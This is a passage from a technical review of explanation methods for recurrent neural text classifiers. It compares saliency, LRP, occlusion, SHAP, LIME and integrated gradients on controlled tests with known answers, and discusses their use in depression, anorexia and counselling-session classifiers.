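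A trajectory attributes each change to the segment where it appears, even if an earlier segment made it possible. For example, "not" seems to have almost no effect, although it reverses the effect of the next word. The model may also give odd results for an incomplete session if it was trained only on complete ones.

Li and colleagues made a similar plot, showing the whole state of an LSTM after each word, for two sentences with opposite sentiments and a "though" in the middle. The difference between the two states shrank when the network read the final words, "interesting" and "boring". Their plot has 60 values per word, whereas a trajectory has one per class and can be read without knowing what the units do.

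In an LSTM that reads forwards and classifies from its last state, a single pass gives every point on the trajectory. A BiLSTM needs a new run for each segment, because its backward half starts at the end of the text. An average therapy session of 196 turns therefore needs 196 runs and about 620,000 word updates in each direction, far fewer than occluding every word would need.

### Cost and treatment of order

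In this table, a pass is one run through a text of $T$ words, forwards or backwards.

| Method | Cost | Gates | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Gradient passes through them and fades if they saturate | Affects the scores but is not visible in them |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Same as saliency | Same as saliency |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 pairs of passes, sometimes 1,000 | Averages over gate values between baseline and text | Same as saliency |
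| Occlusion | $T$ forward passes plus the original | Recomputes them for each deletion | Keeps the original order and never tests another |
| LRP | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | No credit to the gate, all to the signal | Same as saliency |
| Contextual decomposition | 1 pass per word or phrase | Splits the product and separates interactions | Can score a phrase as a sequence |
| LIME | 1 forward pass per sample, often 5,000 | Recomputes them for each sample | No variable for position |
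| SHAP | Up to $2^T$ forward passes, or a sample of them | Recomputes them for each selection | Keeps the original order and never tests another |
| Deep SHAP | Forward passes for text and reference, 1 backward pass | Depends on the software's rule for products | Same as saliency |
| Attention weights | None beyond the prediction | Not covered | Hidden inside the states that the weights multiply |
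| Prediction trajectory | 1 forward pass, or 1 per segment for a BiLSTM | Recomputes them as the text grows | Shows the effect of each segment in sequence |

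## Controlled tests in which the right explanation is known

Occlusion can give "hopeless" a negative score where the Shapley method gives it a positive one. It is hard to tell whether a method has made a mistake on an ordinary trained classifier, because nobody knows which words the prediction depended on. Researchers have therefore built artificial cases in which they know which inputs matter. They choose a task that can be solved only by using certain inputs, set a network's weights by hand, or plant a signal in random data. They then compare each explanation method's scores with the known answer.

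### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers. Each input is a series of two-entry vectors. At two random positions, the first entry is one of the numbers to be added or subtracted, and the second is zero. At every other position, the first entry is zero and the second is a filler number that doesn't affect the correct answer. Fifty networks learned to add the two numbers, and another fifty learned to subtract the second number from the first. The networks trained on series of 4 to 10 vectors and were almost exactly right on test series of 13 or 14.

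The arithmetic determines the right scores. If the first number is 0.9 and the second is 0.6, a subtraction network outputs 0.3, so their scores should be +0.9 and −0.6, and every filler should score zero. Over 2,500 test series, the first number's score should therefore have a correlation of 1 with that number. The second number's score should have a correlation of 1 with that number in addition and −1 in subtraction.

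The table gives averages over the 50 networks for each task. The four versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) differ only in how they divide relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies.

| Method | Addition: first, second number | Subtraction: first, second number | Subtraction: share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.979, −0.988 | 98% |
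| LRP, all to the signal | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.985, −0.993 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.990, −0.690 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.000, 1.000 | −0.259, −0.500 | 49% |
| LRP, equal halves | 0.290, 0.515 | 0.077, −0.289 | 42% |
| LRP, in proportion | 0.008, 0.101 | 0.031, −0.084 | 15% |
| LRP, in proportion to absolute size | 0.070, 0.124 | 0.012, −0.230 | 15% |

Four of the seven methods pass the addition test, but only two pass the subtraction test. Arras and colleagues point out that a model can add the numbers without regard to order, as a bag-of-words model would. To subtract, the network has to track which number came first, and it uses its gates to do this. The bottom two rules fail both tests. In subtraction, they assign 15% of the relevance to the two numbers, which is what an even spread over 13 or 14 positions would give.

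Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the networks always received two numbers during training and respond oddly when one is missing. Occlusion assigns about three quarters of the relevance to the fillers, so replacing a filler with zeros must change the output. A slight change to a filler hardly affects the output, however, since gradient times input assigns the fillers less than 2%. Zeros probably have a larger effect because a vector of two zeros also never occurs in the training data. Occlusion correctly measures how the network responds to such a vector, but that response reveals little about how the network handled the original series.

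Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates caused contextual decomposition to fail in subtraction. The method had done well when its designers, Murdoch and colleagues, compared its word scores with the weights of a logistic regression trained on the same film reviews. The correlation was 0.76, against 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. Arras and colleagues object that logistic regression ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. This comparison therefore could not have revealed a failure like the one in subtraction.

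### Deleting words from film reviews

Arras and colleagues also tested the methods on real text, where they did not know the right scores. They used a BiLSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy. They deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences that had at least ten words, and measured the change in accuracy.

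If the classifier had labelled a sentence correctly, they deleted the words with the highest scores for the true class first, which should lower accuracy. If it had labelled the sentence wrongly, they started with the lowest scores, because deleting words that count against the true class should raise accuracy. They reported the changes in accuracy on a scale where random deletion is 0 and deletion guided by occlusion is 100.

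| Method | Highest scores first | Lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, by probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, by class score | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Saliency | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, in proportion | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, equal halves | −3 | 3 |
| LRP, in proportion to absolute size | −1 | −1 |

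Occlusion has an advantage here because it computes its scores in nearly the same way as the test evaluates them. Saliency does worse than random in the second column because its scores have no sign, so the lowest ones go to words that hardly matter, such as "the", rather than to words that count against the true class.

Contextual decomposition fails the subtraction test but does well in this one, while gradient times input passes the subtraction test but does only moderately well in this one. Only LRP with all relevance going to the signal does well in both. Arras and colleagues then used this version of LRP to examine errors. The classifier misclassified "it never fails to engage us", and the heat-map suggested that it had responded to "fails" but not to "never", although it did respond to "never" in "never engages us". A screening classifier could make the same mistake with "I never feel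 hopeless", and a heat-map of this kind might help someone find it.

### Documents made from pieces of other documents

Deleting words leaves broken sentences, which may affect the classifier in ways unrelated to the words' importance. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, kept the sentences whole. They shuffled sentences from many test documents, joined them ten at a time and had the network classify each hybrid document. If the network labels a hybrid as a positive review, the word that an explanation method scores highest for "positive" should come from a review that really was positive. The method earns a point each time it does.

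They did this with Yelp reviews and with posts from 20 internet newsgroups. In a separate test, they trained LSTMs to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the subject, "link", should get the top score, although "editor" is closer to the missing verb. The table shows how often each method was right for the LSTMs.

| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Subject of the verb |
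|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 67% | 25% | 63% |
| Gradient times input | 81% | 59% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 85% | 60% | 78% |
| Occlusion | 74% | 60% | 86% |
| LRP, all to the signal | 91% | 79% | 86% |
| DeepLIFT, with gates as fixed weights | 94% | 78% | 85% |
| LIMSSE | 93% | 83% | 67% |
| A word picked at random | 70% | 22% | 27% |

Choosing a random word works well on Yelp because there are only two classes, and the network tends to choose the class that supplied most of the text. Saliency does slightly worse than choosing at random. LIMSSE, a version of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed for text, runs the network on extracts of one to six words, so it can find a telling phrase but not a subject far from its verb. In the verb test it barely beats the rule of always choosing the last word, which is right 66% of the time.

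The right explanations in these tests are known only approximately. A positive review can contain a complaint, and "few" is a good clue to a plural verb even though it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparison between methods more than the percentages. They did not rely on people to mark the important words, because people may miss words that a network uses. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network has probably learned it as a sign of that topic. LRP highlighted the name in one post, but the human annotator had not marked it.

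### Networks with weights set by hand

In the tests so far, the researchers knew what the task required but could not be sure how the networks solved it. Hao removed this uncertainty by choosing every weight. He built four LSTMs that solve their tasks perfectly:

- One decides whether a string has more a's than b's, using its cell as a counter that goes up for each a and down for each b.
- Two decide whether a string contains a followed at any distance by b, or one of three similar pairs of letters. One of them uses counters. The other imitates a finite-state automaton, which moves from one state to the next as it reads each letter.
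- One predicts which closing bracket should come next, using a stack of the brackets that are still open.

Hao tested occlusion, saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients and a version of LRP that assigns all relevance to the signal. Every method produced wrong heat-maps for some networks. Only gradient times input and integrated gradients fully matched his expectations, and only on the first network.

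The two networks that look for pairs of letters give the same answer for every string, but their heat-maps differ. In "aacb", both a's and the b matter and the c does not. For the automaton network, saliency, gradient times input and LRP highlight only the b, because they give a score only to the last letter. Occlusion highlights the second a, the c and the b. Replacing a letter with zeros resets this network to its starting state, so its answer depends only on the letters that follow. Replacing the c leaves only "b", which changes the answer from yes to no. The c therefore gets a score, even though deleting it would leave the answer unchanged.

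To compare the methods numerically, Hao deleted the highest-scoring letter, recomputed the scores and repeated this until the string contained none of the pairs. A good method should need few deletions. The table gives the average percentage of each string that was deleted, over 100 random strings.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
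| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP, all to the signal | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible order | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients is close to the best possible result on the counter network and close to random on the automaton network. Good results on one network therefore do not guarantee good results on another that makes the same predictions, and someone with a trained classifier does not know which of these designs the classifier resembles.

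Saturation causes further errors. In the counter network for letter pairs, each count goes up by $\tanh(u)$, where Hao chooses $u$. At $u = 8$ the tanh is almost flat, and gradient times input gives every letter a score of zero. Integrated gradients still gives scores, but they differ noticeably between $u = 8$, 16 and 64, although the counter's steps differ by less than 0.001. This happens because the method averages gradients over scaled-down versions of the letters, to which the networks respond differently. At 5% of full strength, a letter would move the counter by $\tanh(0.4) = 0.38$ in the first network and by $\tanh(3.2) = 0.997$ in the last.

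LRP produces blank stretches for a different reason. In the network that counts a's and b's, the string "aabba" brings the counter to 0 after four letters and to one step above 0 at the end. LRP passes relevance back from one cell state to the previous one in proportion to what was carried over:

$$R(c_{t-1}) \approx \frac{f_t\,c_{t-1}}{c_t}\,R(c_t).$$

When $c_{t-1}$ is zero, nothing passes further back, so the last "a" receives all the attribution and the first four letters receive none. Hao tested whether less saturated gates would help. With gates at 0.982, this happened in only 0.2% of test strings, but the network's accuracy fell to 90.1%. With gates at 0.999, the network was fully accurate, but it happened in 22.0% of strings. With gates at 0.99995, it happened in 92.3%.

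A depression classifier that mostly counts words could have the same problem. If two despairing remarks and two cheerful ones cancelled out before a client said "lonely", the heat-map might colour only "lonely". But a network with hundreds of units is unlikely to have them all at zero at once, so complete blanks should be rarer than in a network with one unit.

### Why LRP passes some tests and fails others

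LRP that assigns all relevance to the signal does well in the arithmetic, word-deletion and hybrid-document tests, but badly on several of Hao's networks. Much of the difference comes from how information travels through the network. The rule, which Arras and colleagues favour, assigns no relevance to gates, so it suits networks whose signals carry the information. In the arithmetic task the relevant information is the size of two numbers, and the good results suggest that the signal carries it.

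In Hao's counter network for letter pairs, an early "a" only allows a later "b" to add to the count that decides the answer. LRP assigns relevance to the "b", which changed the count, and none to the "a". The automaton network clears its cell at every step, so an early letter can affect the answer only through the gates and the signal of the next step. LRP stops tracing this effect after one letter, probably because the information passes through the gates.

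The studies also define the right explanation differently. Hao expects a score for every letter that belongs to a pair or whose removal would change the network's answer. LRP shows which letters put content into the final state. By that definition, crediting only the b is a fair description of the counter network, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know what the answer depended on. In a clinical text, "used to" may work like the a, contributing little itself but changing what later words contribute.

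Hao's gates are also more extreme than most. He set them to the sigmoid of 50, which a computer rounds to exactly 1, whereas trained gates vary. But extreme saturation does not always hurt LRP. On the bracket network, it made all three gradient-based methods fail, and LRP was the only one of the five methods that gave reasonable heat-maps.

"LRP" can refer to different rules. In an earlier comparison, Ancona and colleagues ranked it behind occlusion and gradient × input on an LSTM for sentiment. Arras and colleagues consider that result inconclusive because the comparison passed relevance through the gates by ordinary gradients, so the scores no longer added up to the output. Clinical researchers who use LRP on an LSTM therefore need to report how they treated the gates.

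### A signal planted early, midway or late

None of these tests used long inputs, where fading gradients should cause the most trouble. Ismail and colleagues generated series of 100 steps with 100 random numbers at each step. They added 1 to a block of these numbers in one class and subtracted 1 in the other. The block covered roughly the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. A saliency map should highlight the block, since everything else is noise.

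They measured the overlap between the saliency map $R$ and the size of the input values $x$:

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

A map that highlights nothing scores 0. Even a perfect map would score below 1, because the noise has nonzero magnitude. Each cell of the table gives the network's accuracy, then the overlap.

| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
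|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| BiLSTM | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.013 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with attention over hidden states | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

The LSTM's blank map for the early block proves little about saliency, because the network's accuracy was 53.4%, close to chance for two classes, so it had hardly used the block. Saliency clearly failed on the middle block. The network reached 98.6% accuracy, which was possible only by using the block, yet the overlap was still 0.000. One possible explanation is that the network had settled into a stable state by step 70.

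Max pooling, which takes the largest value of each hidden unit across all steps, provides similar evidence for the early block, where the network was 99.9% accurate but its map was almost blank. Bin Saeed and Ahmed's classifier for Reddit posts also uses max pooling, but the result may not carry over because their classifier is a BiLSTM and reads text. The BiLSTM in the tests had poor accuracy on early blocks even though its backward half reads them last, probably because it classified from the state at the final step, where the backward half has read only one item.

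The remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose is to change the network. With input-cell attention, the LSTM receives a weighted mixture of all inputs so far at each step, instead of the current input alone:

$$A_t = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\bigr), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

Here $X_t$ contains the inputs from step 1 to step $t$, and the weights in each row of $A_t$ sum to 1. $M_t$ replaces $x_t$ in the gate equations. In the experiments, the rows of $M_t$ were averaged into a single vector. The last step receives every input directly, so the gradient can reach an early input without passing through the forget gates. Applying the mechanism to only the last ten steps delayed the fading but did not prevent it.

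The improvement is limited. A second measure adds up the differences between the map and an ideal one, on a scale where a blank map scores 1. For the middle block, the ordinary LSTM scored 1.003 and the network with input-cell attention 0.891. When the block's position varied from one series to the next, the modified network's accuracy was only 77.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary attention over the hidden states. The mechanism also needs many weights for long texts, nearly 20 million for each row of $A_t$ in a session of 6,300 words. Because it requires training a new network, it cannot explain a classifier already in use.

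A test on brain scans supports the finding. The networks had to identify which task a person was doing from a recording of the task followed by rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone performed at chance, so the rest period held no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the values in the top tenth of the ordinary LSTM's saliency map came from that period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the values that the input-cell network ranked highest lowered it by 6%. The LSTM therefore depended on parts of the recording that its own map had not ranked highly.

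That study tested only plain saliency. In a follow-up, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested ten methods, including integrated gradients, occlusion and Deep SHAP, on 70 synthetic datasets. They examined only networks with more than 95% accuracy, which avoids the problem with the early block. For the LSTM, masking the inputs that a method ranked highest did not clearly harm performance more than masking inputs at random.

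Across all the network designs, the methods were better at finding the right steps than the right numbers within a step. Errors within a step matter less for text, where each step is a word and users add up the scores over its vector. Ismail and colleagues also propose a correction that substantially improved the saliency maps without changing the network. It first measures how much the map changes when each step is masked, then does the same for the numbers within the important steps, and multiplies the two results.

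### Shortcuts planted in real text

Random numbers and strings of letters differ greatly from clinical notes. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used real text instead. They inserted invented words into copies of some film reviews and online comments, and set the labels of those copies by a rule. In the simplest rule, a single invented word determines the label. In another, the word determines the label only if a second invented word is also present. In a third, the order of two invented words determines the label.

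They then trained a BiLSTM and the transformer BERT on the mixture of original and altered texts. Both were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts with planted words, whereas models trained only on the originals scored 50%, so the planted words must have determined the predictions. The table shows the fraction of planted words that each method ranked at the top for the longer film reviews, which average about 200 words.

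| Method | BiLSTM: one word, word in context, ordered pair | BERT: one word, word in context, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99, 0.67, 0.80 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 |

Every method finds the planted word in the BiLSTM when the rule involves only one, but none finds more than about four fifths of the planted words when the rule involves two. A score near 0.5 typically means a method finds one of the two words and misses the other. Saliency is the best method for BERT and among the worst for the BiLSTM, so a recommendation based on transformers may be wrong for a recurrent network. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections let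 signals skip layers.

Each result comes from a single training run, and the study did not include LRP or SHAP.

### Tests since 2025

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) instead removed the signal, training BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on strings of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. Since no position could predict the label, the top score should fall equally often on all 20. It did not for any of the six methods they tried. Saliency was usually the most biased toward certain positions, and in one condition it was strongly biased toward the start of the string.

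A network trained on random labels may still have learned an arbitrary dependence on position, and scores that reflect this dependence would be faithful to the network. Kamp and colleagues therefore compare methods on the same networks, so that any difference in scores must come from the methods. The method that disagreed most with the others always had the strongest position bias. Two common deletion tests did not detect this bias. The study did not include recurrent networks, but the same check would be easy to run on one. If a method kept highlighting the end of counselling transcripts after the network was trained on shuffled labels, users would have reason to doubt a heat-map that highlights the end of a transcript when the network was trained on the real labels.

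Recent work has also built such tests for time series. Research groups had each been writing their own software for this, so *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides a shared package that generates series with a planted signal, records the signal's location and scores explanations. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) places a known pattern at random positions, so that researchers can compare attributions with the pattern's position as well as test them by altering the input. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) plants the causes of future values in its data, because tests on real data require choices about how to alter the input, and a known answer makes those choices unnecessary.

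These studies make controlled tests easier to repeat and give stronger reasons to distrust deletion tests used alone. None of them tests a recurrent text classifier, so they do not change the ranking of methods for such classifiers.

### What the tests say about a clinical classifier

Plain saliency was the most consistently poor method for LSTMs. It did worse than choosing a random word on Yelp hybrids, did no better than random order on Hao's letter-pair networks, and showed nothing for a signal the network had used. LRP with all relevance going to the signal has the best record on trained LSTMs, but it can miss a word that works by changing the effect of later words, as in Hao's networks. Gradient times input and occlusion each did well in some tests and badly in others.

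Arras and colleagues describe their arithmetic test as necessary but not sufficient. If a method cannot explain how a single unit performs subtraction, there is little reason to trust it on a network with hundreds of units that processes real language. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a depression classifier may combine many faint cues, whereas the tests mostly have one strong cue. Bastings and colleagues likewise warn that results from fully synthetic data or hand-built networks may not hold for real datasets.

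The test inputs were also much shorter than therapy sessions. The arithmetic series had at most 14 steps, the random series 100 and the film reviews about 200 words, while the average therapy session has about 6,300 words. The tests therefore don't show that any method can find a decisive remark made early in a session.

The developers of a screening classifier could test explanation methods on it by adapting the method of Bastings and colleagues. They would insert pairs of invented words early, midway and late in some transcripts, with the order of the words in each pair determining the label. After retraining the classifier and confirming that it had learned the rule, they could see which explanation methods find the pairs at each position. The result would apply to the retrained classifier, which might still handle invented pairs differently from real expressions such as "hopeless" and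 "not since March".

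## Which explanation methods have been tried on mental health and clinical text

Relevance propagation has performed best on trained LSTMs in tests with known answers, but none of the applications described here uses it. They mostly use attention weights, LIME, integrated gradients or SHAP, probably because these are easy to obtain for almost any classifier. Most research in the field uses social media data, with more than 80% of the studies in the survey by Ibrahimov and colleagues drawing on Reddit or X. The most common classifiers are transformers and traditional machine learning models, so recurrent networks are a minority.

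### Attention over words and posts

Uban, Chulvi and Rosso (2021), in *Understanding Patterns of Anorexia Manifestations in Social Media Data with Deep Learning*, trained a hierarchical network with attention on 823,754 Reddit posts by 1,287 people. About a tenth of them had said online that they had been diagnosed with anorexia, and the rest were active in the same forums. The second-level LSTM processes posts in groups of 50, ordered by date. The network also receives the frequencies of function words and of words on topics such as food, health and fear.

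The network's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with anorexia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, so random guessing would give 0.5. The transformer RoBERTa had a lower AUROC, 0.83, but slightly better precision and recall.

To study timing, Uban and colleagues trained the network on one sequence per person and plotted the attention weight at each position in the posting history. Among people with anorexia, later posts generally had larger weights. The researchers take this as a sign that posts become more revealing over time. But the LSTM's state at a late post also contains information from earlier posts, so late states might get more weight even if late posts were no more revealing. Shuffling the posts would help separate the two explanations, because large weights would stay at the end if they depend on position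 but move with the posts if they depend on content.

Other researchers had questioned whether attention weights explain predictions, so Uban and colleagues also examined the 32 numbers that the second-level LSTM outputs for each person. In a two-dimensional plot of these outputs, the people with anorexia seemed to form two groups, and a clustering algorithm put 31 in one and 43 in the other. The larger group overlapped with the controls, and its language fell between that of the smaller group and the controls. Words about eating and drinking made up 1.15% of the text in the smaller group, 0.82% in the larger group and 0.38% among controls. The larger group was in the middle on 30 of the 36 language categories that differed significantly across all three groups.

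Uban and colleagues suggest that the two groups have different patterns of symptoms. The intermediate values also fit a simpler explanation, in which people differ mainly in how much they write about food, the body and health, and the algorithm splits a continuous scale in two. Under either explanation, the network is most likely to miss people with anorexia who seldom mention eating, the body, health or anxiety, since the misclassified examples contained fewer words about these topics. The same researchers address the problem for mental disorders more generally in *On the Explainability of Automatic Predictions of Mental Disorders from Social Media* (2021).

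Amini and Kosseim (2020), in *Towards Explainability in Using Deep Learning for the Detection of Anorexia*, tested whether the posts with the highest attention weights are the ones that matter. They used the same Reddit collection, but their classifier was a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns and is not recurrent. They ranked each person's posts by attention weight and gave the trained classifier only the top post, then the top two, and so on up to 1,000. As posts were added, accuracy, precision and F1 generally rose towards their full-history values, while recall fell.

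They repeated this with a plain average of the posts instead of a weighted one. The plain average gave a higher F1 with up to about 30 top-ranked posts. With more posts, its F1 fell, presumably because less relevant posts now counted as much as the top ones. The posts that attention ranked highest therefore contained much of the useful evidence. A comparison with randomly chosen posts would have strengthened the result, but neither experiment included one.

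The fall in recall shows that the posts ranked highest by attention mostly contain evidence for anorexia, because the classifier tended to label people as anorexic when it was given only those posts. The top post of a person it classified as anorexic also had about seven times the weight of the top post of a person it classified as healthy. An attention map is therefore likely to be less informative when the classifier labels someone healthy, which includes every case of anorexia it misses.

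Amini and Kosseim do not expect their result to hold automatically for recurrent networks. Their classifier computes each post's vector from that post alone, whereas a recurrent network's hidden states mix information from several items.

Han, Mao and Cambria (2022), in *Hierarchical Attention Network for Explainable Depression Detection on Twitter*, avoided this problem by replacing the LSTM with attention layers. Their network is not recurrent, and each tweet keeps its own vector until the final weighted average. In their comparison, it reached an F1 of 0.985 on validation data, while a version with an LSTM reached 0.966 with four times as many parameters per layer. The network is easier to explain, but it treats a person's tweets as an unordered set, so it cannot detect a change over time.

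Its labels also make the task easier than screening. The depressed users had tweeted that they had been diagnosed with depression, and the others had never used a word containing "depress". Deleting words containing "depress", along with others such as "anxiety" and "disorder", lowered the average F1 from 0.973 to 0.928, so the network did not depend on them entirely.

Han and colleagues show the explanations for two depressed users. One user's top tweets mention allergies, a bad night and nerves before an interview, while most of the other's report shootings, arrests and deaths. The network also weights metaphors, which a separate program reduces to pairs of concepts. Both users had the pair "level is importance", and Han and colleagues suggest that thinking in these terms may make depression worse. Two users are too few to support that suggestion, especially without a comparison with people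 who are not depressed. Zogan, Razzak and colleagues, in *Explainable Depression Detection with Multi-Aspect Features Using a Hybrid Deep Learning Model*, also use a hierarchical attention network to explain predictions about social media users.

Some studies include attention but do not use it to explain anything. Shen, Yang and Lin (2022), in *Automatic Depression Detection*, trained a BiLSTM with attention on interview transcripts and a GRU on the recordings. Their labels come from self-rated symptom questionnaires. On the transcripts alone, the BiLSTM reached an F1 of 0.83 on American interviews and 0.65 on short interviews with 162 Chinese students.

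Shen and colleagues added attention to emphasise the sentences that contribute most, but they never show which sentences those were. Their formula has no softmax, so the weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, which would make a heat-map of them hard to read. To get more examples of depressed students, they put each student's three answers into all six possible orders, which probably taught the network to ignore the order of the answers.

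Sensitive text is also difficult to publish with its explanation. *Hierarchical neural model with attention mechanisms for the classification of social media*, by Ive, Gkotsis and colleagues, applied an early hierarchical recurrent network to posts about mental health. According to Amini and Kosseim, the paper showed attention weights beside paraphrases of the original sentences. Uban and colleagues also altered their example post because the text was sensitive. Such changes protect the writer, but readers see weights beside words that the network may never have received.

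### LIME and integrated gradients on the causes of distress

*Explainable Causal Analysis of Mental Health on Social Media Data* (Saxena, Garg and Ansari, 2022) compared LIME with integrated gradients on Reddit posts. The classifier had to identify the reason for the writer's distress. For "Five years now and still no job. I am done with my life," the right category is jobs and careers. The other categories are bias or abuse, medication, relationships, alienation and no stated reason. Trained annotators chose the category for each post and marked the passage that gave the reason, and a clinical psychologist and a rehabilitation counsellor checked their work.

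The study explains four networks: an LSTM, a BiLSTM, a network with convolutional and LSTM layers, and a convolutional network, the only one that is not recurrent. All four were trained on just 1,699 posts and correctly classified between 45% and 51% of the 370 test posts.

Saxena and colleagues then compared each method's top words with the passages that the annotators had marked. They used two measures. One is the cosine similarity between the average word vectors of the two texts. The other, word mover's distance, is the smallest total distance needed to move the words of one text onto the words of the other in vector space. LIME's words were closer to the annotators' passages in 47 of the 48 comparisons (four networks, six categories and two measures).

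This makes LIME the more plausible method, but not necessarily the more faithful one. The networks misclassified about half the posts, and a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should often highlight text outside the passage that supports the right answer. Saxena and colleagues do not report the similarities separately for right and wrong predictions. LIME also had no clear advantage over integrated gradients when Bastings and colleagues tested both on a BiLSTM with planted words.

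The similarities are also hard to interpret because the averaged word vectors of two English texts tend to be alike. Even in the category for posts with no stated reason, the cosine similarity was between 0.72 and 0.79. The medication category was hardly better, at 0.69 to 0.82. The highest values, up to 0.90, were for jobs and careers. The study has no baseline for comparison, such as randomly chosen words from the same posts.

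The similarities did not track how well the networks classified text either. All four networks did worst or nearly worst on the bias or abuse category, with F1 scores between 0.17 and 0.30, yet their explanations there had similarities of 0.77 to 0.84. A clinician who judged the networks by how sensible the highlighted words looked would not have noticed how often the networks were wrong.

### Change across posts and interviews

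Few of these applications explain how the timing of posts or remarks affected a prediction, even when the classifier processes them in order. *LMILAtt* (Yang, 2025) passes each person's posts on the Chinese platform Weibo through an LSTM in date order. The LSTM is part of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its own input, and an attention layer then weights the resulting features. Yang says the model captures how depressive tendencies develop, but gives no example and leaves interpretability to future work.

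The model reached 96.9% accuracy on 10,000 users, half of them depressed, with labels that psychologists and psychiatrists had reviewed. This accuracy does not show that the model used changes over time, because post length alone could help to separate the groups. In the full dataset, depressed users' posts average 100 characters, compared with 53 for other users. A list of highly weighted posts would not show whether the model relied on length.

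Yang compares this model with one that does explain timing, the Multi-Scale Temporal Prototype Network of Kuang and colleagues. That network divides a person's posts into periods and compares each period with learned examples of depressive symptoms. It can then indicate which symptoms appeared and how long they lasted, which matters because a diagnosis of depression depends partly on duration. In Yang's comparison, Kuang's network missed 23% of depressed users, while Yang's model missed 5%.

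Bin Saeed and Ahmed feed posting times into their Reddit classifier and use an attention layer to weight them against the text. These weights could show how much a prediction depended on timing overall, but not whether the hour, weekday or month mattered.

Another approach builds change into the model's input. Vyalla, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection*, observe that most explainable methods rely on attention or fixed language features and often do not model psychological change explicitly. Their own model is a graph network rather than a recurrent one. It marks each utterance in an interview for eight kinds of evidence, including hopelessness, withdrawal and poor sleep. If $p_t$ is the list of marks for utterance $t$, the link to the next utterance carries the difference

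$$e_{t,t+1} = p_{t+1} - p_t .$$

If a client first mentions hopelessness in the fifth utterance, the entry for hopelessness rises by 1 between the fourth and fifth utterances. An analyst can read this change directly instead of recovering it from a hidden state.

Another module identifies earlier utterances that may have triggered each symptom statement. Vyalla and colleagues call these links causal and report a 20% improvement in how highly the module ranks the triggers. The links concern the course of the conversation, so clinicians should not interpret them as causes of the illness.

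### SHAP on Korean counselling sessions

Choi and colleagues applied SHAP to a recurrent network in more detail than the other studies described here. Their data were 1,661 Korean counselling sessions of about 30 minutes each. Two clinical psychologists read the records and the client's main complaint, and marked depression, anxiety and substance use disorder as present or absent. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The classifier is a hierarchical BiLSTM with attention over words and utterances, and three sigmoid outputs give a separate probability for each condition.

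The F1 score was 0.90 for depression, 0.85 for anxiety and 0.78 for substance use, and the average (macro-F1) was 0.84. The best transformer reached 0.82. Transformers of this kind usually accept only about 512 tokens, so the recurrent network may have scored higher partly because it received the whole session. A version with attention but no BiLSTMs still reached 0.80, so most of the performance did not depend on recurrence. Similarly, models based on word counts come close to recurrent networks on Yelp reviews.

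Choi and colleagues then used Deep SHAP to find the words that contributed most to each probability on average. English translations of the top five are:

| Condition | Words with the highest average SHAP values |
|---|---|
| Depression | depressed, struggling, suicide, sad, lonely |
| Anxiety | anxiety, worry, tense, panic, restless |
| Addiction (substance use disorder) | addiction, alcohol, smoking, gambling, gaming |

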